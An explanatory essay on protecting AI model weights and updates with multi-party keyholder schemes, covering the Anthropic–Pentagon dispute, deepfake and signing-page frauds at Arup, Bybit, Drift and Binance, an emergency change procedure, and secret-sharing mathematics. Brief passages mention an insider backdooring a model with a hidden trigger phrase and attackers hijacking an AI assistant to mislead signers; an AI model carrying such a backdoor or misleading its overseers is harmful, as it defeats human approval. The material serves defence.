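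This is a strong argument for buying from someone else, which the department was free to do. Anthropic's chief executive had repeatedly offered to help the department switch. It is a weaker defence of the measures that went further. The California court ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The court noted that Hegseth had considered treating the company as essential to national security days before declaring it a threat, and that Michael had written "we are very close here" about a new contract the day after the formal designation.

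On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way, two to one, under a different statute. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

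According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority held that a supplier can be a risk because of "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", so the government did not have to show hostile intent. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. If that reading stands, a supplier that openly insists on a safety limit can face the same exclusion as a saboteur.

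On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had overturned three rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The California ruling remains in force.

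Anthropic kept its limits, but they now restrain the department much less. Hegseth had told the company he had many other suppliers who never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon around the time of the deadline. When several companies can supply a similar model, the arrangement resembles a 1-of-n scheme, in which any one willing supplier is enough. An agreement among all the leading companies would raise the threshold, but it would also give them the collective veto that Thayer and Hegseth object to.

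### The June directive

On 12 June 2026 the US government used legal compulsion to stop access to a model. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department sent it a letter requiring a licence for any foreign person to access Fable or its related model Mythos. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for all customers.

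Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received the government's letter at 5.21 pm that day, with no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but said the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It still accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law.

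The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

If the safeguards had really failed, the power to stop a model within hours would have been valuable, and a mistaken 18-day halt is far easier to undo than a mistaken release. But outsiders could not judge whether the halt was a mistake, because the government did not publish its evidence. Officials can also use such a power to bargain in other disputes. Only months earlier, another department had punished the same company for refusing its terms.

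### Keyholders in several countries

Spreading keyholders across countries limits what one government can force them to approve. If a 3-of-5 scheme has two keyholders in the United States and one each in Britain, Switzerland and Japan, an American order can compel only two approvals. A gag order on those two would not stop the other three from speaking.

Having foreign keyholders protects the weights only if a technical lock enforces the threshold. If the rule exists only in company policy, a government can order whoever runs the computers to ignore it. With a lock, the company cannot comply alone, as Schelling recommended, although a court might punish it for making itself unable to comply. If the company has the power to replace its foreign keyholders, a government could order it to do so. Foreign keyholders may also have relatives or property in the United States, or live under governments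 willing to help the US government.

Foreign keyholders would not have helped Anthropic in June, because the order was to stop, and Anthropic could comply without a quorum's approval. They could have made the scheme harder to operate. A foreign keyholder who had to test Mythos before approving a change would have lost lawful access to it overnight. If three of the five had been in that position, no change could have gone through until the order ended.

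Spreading keyholders across more countries also lets more governments apply pressure. If five keyholders are each in a different country, one government can compel only one of the three approvals needed under a 3-of-5 rule, but under a 5-of-5 rule any of the five governments could block every decision by forcing its keyholder to refuse. A keyholder in a country without independent courts has little protection against an order to approve or to refuse. An arrangement that blocks an abusive order would equally block a justified one, such as a court's demand for the weights of a model that had caused a disaster.

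Some companies promise to resist in court instead. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that Microsoft has pledged to its European customers that it would sue if any government ordered it to suspend its services there. Microsoft has not pledged to disobey such an order, so customers would still lose access during the case unless a judge suspended the order first.

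## How are keyholders impersonated or tricked into approving?

A deceived keyholder does not know what their signature will do, unlike one who signs under a threat or a court order. An impersonated keyholder may not know that anyone has asked for an approval.

An impostor can pass as a colleague, so that people act on an approval the real colleague never gave. Genuine keyholders can also be tricked into using their own keys to sign something other than what they think they are approving. Identity checks can stop an impostor but not a disguised request, because everyone who signs the request is who they say they are.

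### A meeting with no colleagues in it

Early in 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. It asked for a secret transaction, and the employee suspected fraud. The employee stopped worrying after joining a video meeting where the financial officer and several other colleagues appeared to be present. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million), and discovered the fraud only after asking head office about the transaction.

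Everyone in the meeting except the victim was fake. Hong Kong police thought the fraudsters had made the figures from public recordings and prepared the footage in advance, since the fake colleagues gave instructions but hardly interacted with the victim. An unexpected question might have exposed them. Software can now answer questions in a cloned voice during a call, so the question would now have to be one that an impostor could not answer.

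Calling the financial officer on a number from the firm's own directory would probably have exposed the fraud. It was discovered through contact with head office, but only after the money had gone. The employee had some reason to feel reassured because several colleagues seemed to agree, but all of them appeared through one meeting link that a stranger had sent. A second approver in the same meeting would have seen the same faces and might have been fooled too.

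In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors were sending texts and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior American officials, mostly to other officials and their contacts. In December it traced the activity back to 2023. In one case in summer 2025, someone imitating Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. Officials like these might hold keys in a government scheme.

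### Can people tell?

Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned the voices of 220 people for *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025). Listeners who compared a clone with a real recording thought they were hearing the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was artificial, they recognised clones about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Lavan and colleagues also found, in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), that listeners judged 58% of voice clones to be human, compared with 62% of genuine human voices. Suppose a keyholder who does as well as these listeners takes 1,000 calls, one of them from a clone. The keyholder would suspect about 380 genuine callers and have a 58% chance of trusting the clone. With so many false alarms, the keyholder would soon stop acting on suspicion.

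People are no better at spotting artificial faces. Gray and colleagues tested 664 volunteers in 2025 on still pictures of real and computer-generated faces. Those with ordinary face recognition spotted 31% of the artificial faces, and those with exceptional face recognition spotted 41%. Five minutes of training on typical errors, such as oddly drawn hair or teeth, raised these figures to 51% and 64%. The benefit probably won't last, because newer generators make fewer such errors.

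These experiments used strangers, and someone who has talked to a colleague every day for years may be better at spotting a fake. But the participants knew that some of the samples were fake, while a keyholder gets no such warning, and cloning has improved since the researchers made their recordings. An organisation should not treat a familiar voice or face as any evidence of identity when the request concerns a controlled act.

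### One page for every signer

Thieves stole nearly $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in February 2025, the largest such theft until then, according to Fortune (2026). Several staff had to approve withdrawals from the wallet that held the money, using keys on separate hardware devices. They viewed what they were approving on a web page run by Safe, a supplier of shared wallets.

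1. The attackers got into a Safe developer's computer and used it to change the code of the web page. Investigators from the security firm Sygnia found the altered code in Safe's cloud storage, as AMBCrypto reports.
2. The altered code acted only on Bybit's transactions, so other customers noticed nothing.
3. Bybit's staff prepared a routine transfer to the wallet they used for daily payments. The page displayed that transfer but sent a different transaction to their devices.
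4. Three signers approved it, including the chief executive, Ben Zhou. The transaction replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one that the attackers had written.
5. The attackers emptied the wallet, and within minutes they restored the original code.

Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) notes that all the signers used the compromised page. No signature threshold would have fixed this common-cause failure, because any additional signers would have read the same false description of the transaction.

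Decoding the transaction on a separate computer, with software from another supplier, and comparing the result with the page should have caught the deception. The signers' devices received the real transaction but showed it as code that few people could read. Once decoded, an instruction to replace a wallet's program is easy to tell apart from a transfer.

Independent displays can restore a threshold's protection if fewer than k keyholders rely on any one display, because an attacker who controls a display can deceive everyone who relies on it. A 3-of-5 rule therefore needs at least three displays, with at most two keyholders on each, and a 2-of-5 rule needs a separate display for each keyholder.

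Alternatively, every keyholder can compare two displays and refuse to sign if they differ. This requires only two suppliers. If each has a 2% chance of falling under an attacker's control and the two fail independently, the chance that an attacker controls both is one in 2,500, compared with one in 50 for a single supplier. But if both displays fetch their description from the same server, an attacker who controls that server can falsify both. The comparison is also tedious, and the displays will match every time until there is an attack, so keyholders will be tempted to skip it.

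### Approvals that waited for the attackers

Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, lost about $285 million on 1 April 2026. *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes how the attackers had posed as a trading firm since the previous autumn. They met Drift's staff at conferences, helped to fix small problems and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. Drift blamed a North Korean group.

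Drift gave control of the platform's settings to a five-member security council, any two of whom could authorise a change that took effect immediately. On Solana, an unused approval normally lapses after about 90 seconds. An optional feature called a durable nonce keeps the approval valid until someone cancels it, so people can sign on an offline computer and send the transaction later.

BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reconstructs the attack from public transaction records. By 23 March the attackers had apparently obtained approvals from two council members. On 27 March Drift changed the council's membership, which cancelled those approvals, but by 30 March the attackers apparently had two approvals again. BlockSec suggests the change may have helped the attackers, because members expect unfamiliar administrative requests when a council is being reorganised.

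On 1 April the attackers waited until Drift completed a legitimate test withdrawal. About a minute later they submitted the two approved transactions, a couple of seconds apart, and became the platform's administrators. They made Drift accept a worthless token of their own as security for loans, inflated the token's price and loosened the limits on withdrawals. They then made 31 withdrawals of real assets over about 12 minutes.

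What the two council members saw when they signed is still unclear. BlockSec thinks that misleading requests tricked them and that their keys were never compromised. The Record reports that Drift's own review found that one contributor may have infected a device by copying the supposed trading firm's code, and another by installing its app. A plain-language statement would have helped if the devices showed accurate requests that the signers couldn't interpret, but if infected devices showed false requests, only a second device would have helped.

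A waiting period should have caught the attack in either case, because it did not depend on what the signers had seen. If a change of administrator had required a two-day wait and a notice to all five members, the other three could have asked why. Crowell & Moring recommend a delay of 24 to 72 hours for such acts and approval by a majority, such as three of five. Requiring a third approval would have helped somewhat by forcing the attackers to deceive one more person, but they had spent months working on Drift's staff and replaced their lost approvals within three days. Michael Pearl of the security firm Cyvers, quoted by index.vn, said of Drift and Bybit that the number of signers was not the core issue.

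Approvals should also expire. *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Solana's developers have proposed abolishing durable nonces, though not before May 2027 and only once a replacement exists. Exchanges and custodians use durable nonces so that they can keep their keys offline, which protects the keys from theft. They need approvals to last long enough to carry from one machine to another, which might take hours, but not for ever.

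### Five months inside Binance

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The theft began with deception, but nobody approved a false transaction. Binance reported the next day, in its *Security Incident Update*, that it had found no evidence that a private key had leaked. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

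According to Binance's account in The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), an engineer on its wallet team downloaded a tool in June that hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but by then the hackers knew what his job was and who worked with him. In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that this engineer went through several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive of a nonexistent company. The interviewers then asked him to download a coding test that contained malware.

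On 20 October the hackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' machines. Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* notes that Binance's report does not explain what the tool did for them. On one of the machines they found a credential for installing programs on Binance's servers. Nine days later they used it to run a script that requested that Binance's signing service send them money, and the service signed.

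Several checks might have interrupted this, but a check at the signing service should have caught it. People cannot approve every customer's withdrawal, so an exchange needs a service that signs automatically. That service could still refuse transfers above an hourly limit, or to unfamiliar addresses, until someone outside the wallet team approved them. At Binance, five wallets sent 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP to one address in four minutes. The wallet engineers must be unable to change the limit, because an attacker who takes over their computers can do whatever they can.

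Sharing the key slowed the response. The hackers had also obtained a standing permission to move money from one Ethereum wallet. According to Onchain Diary, several machines held that wallet's key jointly, so no machine could cancel the permission alone, and staff had to invent a procedure during the attack. They cancelled it at ten past midnight, 14 minutes after the last unauthorised transfer and about four hours after the first. Organisations that share control should write and rehearse a procedure for revoking permissions before they need it.

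Ori Segal, who runs a company that sells software for detecting suspicious activity on video calls, told The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element in the hack was the use of the victim's own AI. He recommended running a stranger's code on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards, and never on a work computer. He also said that engineers who suspect a job interview is fake are less likely to report it, because they would have to admit to looking for another job. Companies should promise in advance not to punish such an admission.

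Busy keyholders will want an AI assistant to summarise long technical requests. If all five use the same assistant, an attacker who hijacks it can mislead them all about what they are approving. If the assistant also has access to their computers, as Binance's hijacked tool apparently did, the attacker might get the keys as well. Keyholders can still use AI to look for problems in a request, but they should read the request itself and use assistants from different suppliers.

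### Checking by another route

The usual defence against an impostor is an out-of-band check, which confirms the request through a different channel from the one that carried it. The simplest is to hang up and ring the colleague on a number from a directory that the requester cannot edit. Criminals can still defeat this check by persuading a phone company to transfer the colleague's number to them, or by putting malware on the colleague's phone. If the colleague doesn't answer, the keyholder has to treat the request as unconfirmed, which is hard when the message says that the colleague is about to board a plane.

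An agreed challenge helps when a keyholder can't trust the phone number. In July 2024 an executive at the carmaker Ferrari took a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. The FBI advises people to agree on a secret word. A word works only until somebody overhears it, and a recorder like the one OpenAI found behind a television would pick up any word spoken in the room, so keyholders should use each word once. They should also keep the list of words on paper, because an attacker who has infected a laptop can read the owner's messages.

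Hardware-bound credentials solve a narrower problem, the phishing and copying of sign-in credentials. The keyholder signs in with a device that contains a private key and never releases it. For each sign-in, the device signs a fresh random number together with the address of the site that asked for it. A signature collected by a fake site contains the wrong address, so the real site rejects it, and the keyholder has no password or code to read out to a convincing caller. A thief also cannot copy the credential to another computer, as the Binance hackers did with the one they found. But the device proves only that someone is using it at the right site. Bybit's signers used hardware devices to sign a transaction they had misread, and malware can still act through a session after the owner has signed in.

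Impostors often insist on urgency or secrecy, because both give the target a reason to skip the verification call. A rule that urgency never justifies an exception removes that reason and protects junior staff, who can cite it to someone who sounds like the chief executive. But following the rule can cause harm in a real emergency, and keyholders will break it the first time that harm would be obvious, unless the organisation has given them something safe to do immediately.

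### An emergency change to a model

Suppose thousands of businesses use an AI company's model, and any three of five keyholders can approve a change to it. At six on a Friday evening, all five receive a message from the head of engineering saying that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the model and that a corrected version must go out within the hour.

1. **Contain the problem.** Any one keyholder can switch off the affected feature or restore an earlier version from a list that the panel has already approved. Nobody then has to approve anything new within the hour. The list should leave out versions with known flaws, or an impostor could use a false alarm to bring one back.
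2. **Confirm the request.** Two keyholders separately ring the head of engineering on a number from their own directory and use an agreed challenge. They ignore any link or number in the message. The call establishes who is asking, and nothing about whether the change is safe.
3. **Fix the file.** Engineers put the corrected model in a store that calculates its hash, or digital fingerprint. Testers who do not report to the head of engineering fetch the file, calculate the hash again on their own machine, run their tests and sign the results together with the hash.
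4. **Produce a readable statement.** The approval system generates it from the file and the signed test results. The statement names the model, gives the hashes of the old and new versions, and says who asked for the change, where it will run, what the tests found and when the approval lapses. The head of engineering can add an explanation in a separate box but cannot edit the rest.
5. **Compare and sign.** Each keyholder reads the statement in the approval system and again on a device from another supplier, and signs the whole statement with a hardware key if the two match. A keyholder who finds a difference refuses and telephones the others.
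6. **Wait.** The change takes effect 12 hours after the third approval. All five keyholders and a security team outside engineering get a notice, and any of them can suspend it while they investigate. Approvals lapse after 24 hours, or at once if the file or the membership of the panel changes.
7. **Check again on installation.** The computers that run the model load the file only if its hash matches the statement and three registered keyholders have signed. An engineer's credential for installing software is not enough.

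Someone impersonating the head of engineering would probably fail at step 2, and a hacked approval page would probably fail at step 5. Approvals collected weeks in advance, as at Drift, would have lapsed, and a stolen credential like the one at Binance would fail at step 7. The signatures protect only the last step, by proving which keys signed which statement. The earlier steps depend on people making the calls and comparisons. If the company has put an AI system in charge of the installation, the signed statement could also help that system verify its instructions.

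If restoring an old version would do harm, the panel could shorten the 12-hour wait for certain small repairs. It would have to define these repairs beforehand and exclude any that could alter the list of keyholders, the monitoring or the waiting period. An attacker would then try to make a harmful change look like a small repair, so the testers, not the person requesting the change, should decide whether it qualifies.

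The readable statement is also weaker here than it would have been at Bybit. Software can fully decode a money transfer, including the amount and destination. Nobody can read from a model's weights how the model will behave, so the statement can only identify the file and describe the test results. If an insider has trained the model to misbehave when it sees a phrase that isn't in the tests, all five keyholders can confirm the request, compare their displays, approve exactly the file described and still release a sabotaged model.

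## What does threshold cryptography guarantee, and what does it leave to people?

A computer can refuse to install a model that lacks the required number of signatures, but counting signatures cannot keep a file secret, because anyone who has the key to an encrypted file can open a copy on their own machine. Threshold cryptography splits the key so that no one person has it, but any k keyholders can use it together.

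### Splitting a secret

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want any six of them, but no fewer, to be able to open a cabinet. With padlocks, every group of five needs a lock that none of its members can open, which takes 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist. Shamir's method instead gives each scientist one number, called a share.

The method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, while one point does not. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara share a secret under a 2-of-3 rule. A dealer, who sets up the scheme, draws a line whose height at x = 0 is the secret, and gives each keyholder the line's height at a different point. All arithmetic is modulo 11, so 0 comes after 10, as on a clock with eleven hours. If the secret is 5 and the dealer picks the slope 3 at random, the line is 5 + 3x.

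- Ann, at x = 1, gets 5 + 3 = 8.
- Ben, at x = 2, gets 5 + 6 = 11, which is 0 on this clock.
- Cara, at x = 3, gets 5 + 9 = 14, which is 3.

Ann and Cara can recover the secret without Ben. From Ann's point to Cara's, the height changes by 3 − 8 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11. The points are two steps apart, so the slope is 3. The secret is the height one step back from Ann's point, which is 8 − 3 = 5.

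Ann cannot rule out any value of the secret on her own. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 8; if it were 1, the slope would be 7; and so on up to a secret of 10, which would need a slope of 9. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to pick any slope. A faster computer would not help her, because her share contains no information about the secret. This depends on the clock arithmetic. With ordinary whole numbers and an upward slope, she could infer from a share of 8 that the secret was less than 8.

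For a higher threshold k, the dealer replaces the line with a curve that takes k points to determine. Real schemes use a prime far larger than 11, so that nobody can guess the secret.

Keyholders can have different numbers of shares. Shamir suggested that a company could require three shares to sign a cheque and give its president three, each vice-president two and each executive one. The president could then sign alone, so a three-share rule does not always require three people to agree. An auditor therefore has to ask how many shares each person has.

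### Removing the dealer and the assembled key

Shamir's basic scheme relies on an honest dealer, who knows the secret, and on an honest machine to combine the shares. Later cryptographers reduced the need to trust either one.

Verifiable secret sharing lets keyholders detect a dealer who hands out bad shares. Suppose the dealer gives Cara 4 instead of 3. Ann and Ben can still recover 5, but Ann and Cara would get 10, and Ben and Cara would get 3. Only Ann and Ben can now recover the secret, and without verification Cara may not find out until she needs her share. Benny Chor, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Baruch Awerbuch introduced verifiable sharing in 1985, and Paul Feldman published a practical version in 1987.

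In Feldman's version the dealer also publishes disguised copies of the secret and the slope. A small example uses powers of 2 and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. If the secret is 5 and the slope is 3, the dealer publishes 2⁵, which leaves 9, and 2³, which is 8. Cara checks that 2 raised to her share leaves the same remainder as 9 × 8³, because 2⁵ × (2³)³ is 2 raised to the height of the line at x = 3. Both leave 8 if her share is 3. A false share of 4 leaves 16, so she knows the dealer has cheated.

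With numbers this small, anyone could try powers of 2 until they reached 9. Real schemes use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to do this on today's computers, although a large quantum computer could. Feldman's check therefore weakens the absolute secrecy of Shamir's scheme.

Distributed key generation removes the dealer. In a method that Torben Pedersen published in 1991, each keyholder deals out shares of a random number, and the key is the sum of those numbers, which nobody calculates. Suppose Ann picks the line 2 + x, Ben 9 + 4x and Cara 5 + 9x, and each sends the others their points on it. Working modulo 11, Ann adds up the three heights at x = 1 and gets 3 + 2 + 3 = 8. Ben gets 4 + 6 + 1, which is 0, and Cara gets 5 + 10 + 10, which is 3. The three lines add up to 5 + 3x, so the keyholders have the same shares as before, but nobody has seen the key, 5.

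Distributed key generation, in which the participants create the key together, defends against a dealer who secretly keeps a copy and against a thief who robs the dealer. It does not help if one administrator runs all the participants' computers. In 1999, Rosario Gennaro and colleagues showed that cheating participants could skew the choice of key in Pedersen's method of distributed key generation, and they proposed a version that prevents this.

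Threshold signatures work without ever assembling the key. In Shamir's cheque-signing example, by contrast, a machine reads three executives' cards, rebuilds the signing key, signs and then destroys the key. An attacker who controlled the machine while it held the key could keep a copy. Yvo Desmedt and Yair Frankel showed in 1989 how each keyholder could instead compute part of the result.

A toy version uses the same remainders after dividing by 23. In it, a document's digital fingerprint is 4, and its signature is 4 raised to the secret key. The full key, 5, would give 4⁵, which leaves 12. Ann uses her share, 8, to compute 4⁸, which leaves 9, and Cara uses hers, 3, to compute 4³, which leaves 18. A machine combines their results as 9⁷ × 18⁵, which also leaves 12. The exponents 7 and 5 are the weights that recover the secret from the two shares, since 7 × 8 + 5 × 3 = 71, which is 5 modulo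 11. The machine receives 9 and 18 but never the shares, and with large numbers it could not work out the shares from those results.

An attacker who takes over the combining machine would need the quorum to take part again for every further signature. That is a real improvement, but the thieves at Bybit needed only one signature.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still collecting threshold schemes for public analysis. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, ask for proofs that each scheme is secure against participants who actively cheat. By mid-October, teams had presented 60 proposals in three rounds, including several for distributed key generation (NIST, 2026). The next stage requires full specifications, open-source code and test results, but NIST had not confirmed the deadlines. For now, an organisation that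 adopts a threshold scheme has to rely on published research and the quality of its supplier's code.

NIST wants a threshold scheme's output to be interchangeable with that of the ordinary version, so that a computer that checks ordinary signatures can check threshold signatures without modification. The drawback is that the signature looks the same whether five people share the key or one person has all of it.

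### Where the guarantee stops

If everything works as designed, any k keyholders can together do anything the key allows, and a smaller group can neither use the key nor learn anything about it.

A quorum can end the sharing of a key. If Ann and Cara, two of the three keyholders, pool their shares once, each can keep the recovered key and act alone from then on. Giving all three keyholders fresh shares of the same key would not stop them. They can also calculate Ben's share and leak it to frame him. Boneh, Partap and Rotem note in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing* that a quorum can do this in many common schemes. If keyholders have separate keys and a computer counts their signatures, as in the design by Fernandez, every act needs the required number of new signatures and nobody can calculate anyone else's key. An organisation should therefore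 split a key only where counting signatures would not work, as with encryption.

Nor can the calculation tell a willing keyholder from a bribed, threatened or deceived one, any more than a program that counts signatures can.

An attacker who controls fewer keyholders than the threshold may still be able to recover the key if the software implements the scheme incorrectly. In 2023 the custody company Fireblocks reported that several cryptocurrency wallets had left out checks that their threshold schemes needed. An attacker who controlled one keyholder's device could have extracted the whole key by taking part in signing. The published theorem assumed those checks, so it did not apply to the wallets.

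### Who leaked it?

If Ann, Ben and Cara hold shares of a secret under a 2-of-3 rule and someone publishes the secret, the secret itself doesn't show which pair reconstructed it. Under a 3-of-5 rule, there would be ten possible trios. The leak also doesn't prove that keyholders were to blame, since the dealer who created the shares might have kept a copy of the secret.

In *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, Goyal, Song and Srinivasan (2021) imagined a buyer who advertises $100 for each share and supplies a program that scrambles the share before the seller hands it over, removing anything that could identify the seller. Selling then carries no risk. Traceable secret sharing is meant to restore the risk by adding a procedure that identifies at least one seller and produces evidence for a court. It also prevents the owner of the secret from faking evidence against an honest keyholder.

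Their scheme does this by dividing each share into two parts. One part contains a secret known only to the keyholder, which the owner would need to frame them. The other hides a secret known only to the owner, which helps the owner trace a leak. To trace one, investigators need the buyer's programs and the scrambled shares, perhaps from an arrest or an undercover purchase, and even then the procedure may fail to identify anyone. The method also requires a threshold of at least four, and each group of sellers that pools its shares must be smaller than the threshold.

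A later method, from *Traceable Secret Sharing* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem, 2024), needs less evidence. It applies when people sell their shares inside a program that reveals the secret once the buyer adds the missing shares. An investigator can identify the sellers just by running the program, without seeing inside it.

Suppose Ann sells such a program with her share inside it. The investigator types in a made-up share of 0 at x = 5, and the program returns 10. Typing in 1 instead returns 7, which is eight steps further round the clock. The answer would have moved three steps if the program contained Ben's share and four if it contained Cara's, so the share must be Ann's. In the full scheme, each keyholder's position x is a large random number, which makes a false match extremely unlikely. Its shares are only twice as long as the secret.

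This works only if there are fewer than k sellers. A full quorum can recover the secret and sell that instead, leaving no program to test. In *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited*, Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025) showed that sellers could easily build programs that escape all the earlier tracing methods, and proposed stronger ones. Tracing is therefore still a research subject, and its main use would be to deter keyholders from selling their shares.

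For encrypted files, the threshold decryption schemes of Boneh, Partap and Rotem make it possible to trace a decryption program to at least one of the keyholders who built it, even if a full quorum of k or more cooperated. In *Catching Many Traitors in Threshold Traitor Tracing*, Boneh, Partap and Zhandry (2026) proved that existing techniques can identify nearly all of those keyholders only if the encrypted messages are longer. The extra length would hardly matter for terabytes of model weights.

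Boneh and colleagues acknowledge that a quorum can avoid being traced by selling a decryption service instead of a program. They argue that buyers may distrust such a service, because the sellers would see the decrypted information first and could exploit it. That would deter someone who wants advance notice of a financial trade, but it would hardly deter a buyer of model weights, which remain useful after others have seen them. The buyer also needs only one file, so the quorum can decrypt it once and hand it over.

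*Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) deals with a colluding quorum differently, by letting one conspirator prove what the others did. Recovering the secret requires a huge number of calculations that one computer can do quickly but that several computers could not do jointly while keeping their inputs hidden from one another. At least one conspirator therefore ends up with proof of the collusion and can use it to make the others forfeit a deposit, much as competition authorities offer leniency to cartel members. The scheme does not help if one person controls all k shares, and it suits secrets that will become public anyway, such as sealed bids, better than weights that must stay secret.

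Signatures are easier to attribute because someone must present a signature for it to have any effect. *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem) describes the most common kind of accountable threshold signature, in which each signer has a separate key and the final signature is k ordinary signatures side by side. If the signers instead share a single split key, they could add a list of their names to the document, but they could just as easily list other people's names.

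Attribution relies on each keyholder being the only person who controls their key. If a thief signs with three stolen keys, the signature identifies the three victims. At Bybit, the approvals identified the right people, but attackers had deceived them. When attribution works, it also gives a briber proof that a bribed keyholder signed.

### What can a key enforce for an AI system?

A company can protect stored model weights by encrypting them with an ordinary key and securing that key with threshold encryption, so that decrypting the weights takes k keyholders. Someone who steals the storage disks, or an administrator who copies them, gets nothing usable.

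Threshold cryptography protects the weights less once the model is running, because the chips have to calculate with the decrypted weights. A company with thousands of servers cannot ask three keyholders to approve every restart. It will probably let a service pass the key to approved machines automatically, and whoever controls that service no longer needs the keyholders. Some chips can keep the weights in protected memory and release them only to an approved program. The company then has to trust the chip maker and whoever approves the program, so changing the approved program should also require a quorum.

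Threshold cryptography cannot protect a copy of a model that someone has already decrypted. Re-encrypting the original under a new key does not affect the copy. Nor does the scheme protect the many intermediate versions produced during training if engineers saved them unencrypted. One way to close this gap is to encrypt weights on the chips during training, as the compute governance proposal would.

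A key can also control updates if every server loads only weights signed by a quorum of keyholders. This stops outsiders from loading unapproved weights, as well as employees who have permission to install software but not to change the checking program. A company that owns the servers could still install a program that skips the check, unless the hardware prevents it.

Keyholders can more easily prevent a model from starting than stop one that is already running. A running server needs nothing more from them, so their refusal has no effect. The company could change that by making each approval expire after a week, so that the model stops unless enough keyholders renew it. But if each of five keyholders were unavailable in 5% of weeks, independently of the others, a 3-of-5 rule would create about a 6% chance of an accidental stop each year. That may be acceptable for an experimental model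 but not for one that runs a hospital's systems.

The largest gap is that a key protects a particular file but doesn't stop the company from training another model. The cost of training a leading model would deter most thieves, but its developer could afford to do it again. If keyholders refuse to release a model, the company could train a similar one and appoint more agreeable keyholders, or none. Engineers who can still use the refused model internally might be able to train the new one on its answers instead of starting from scratch.

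Keyholders could prevent an unapproved training run only if they also controlled the computing power. Researchers have proposed chips that stop working, or slow down, unless they receive a regularly renewed licence. If each licence needed a quorum's signature, the keyholders could refuse to sign one for that run. They would need a reliable way to know what the chips were being used for, and chips without the feature would still work without anybody's signature.

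## How do key ceremonies and rotation resist capture?

The internet already depends on signatures that a quorum has to keep renewing. The domain name system (DNS) turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and an extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that computers can detect forged answers. These signatures lead back to a single key, the root key signing key, which ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, manages through its IANA unit. If nobody used the key for several months, its signatures would lapse and computers that check them would reject genuine answers.

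ICANN normally uses the key four times a year, each time at a key ceremony, a scripted and witnessed procedure for creating, using or replacing a key. Ceremonies alternate between two guarded sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia.

### Inside a ceremony

The private key is stored in hardware security modules, devices that sign data without revealing the key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) describes the people needed to make a module sign.

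1. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness, both staff, enter the room together. Neither may be there alone.
2. Two other employees each open one safe. One safe contains the modules and the other contains seven deposit boxes. Nobody may have both combinations.
3. Volunteers from outside the organisation, called crypto officers, each bring the key to one box. A box opens only with the officer's key and a second key that the administrator keeps. Inside is a smart card in a sealed bag.
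4. Any three of the seven cards activate the module.
5. The administrator loads a request from Verisign, the company that maintains the root of the DNS. To confirm that nobody has altered it, a Verisign representative reads out its hash, or software traces the request back to the previous one.
6. The module signs. Staff put the cards and equipment into new sealed bags and return them to the safes before anyone leaves.

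Each site has its own seven officers, and none may serve at both. Another seven volunteers each hold a share of the key that encrypts the backup, and any five of them can recover that key after a disaster.

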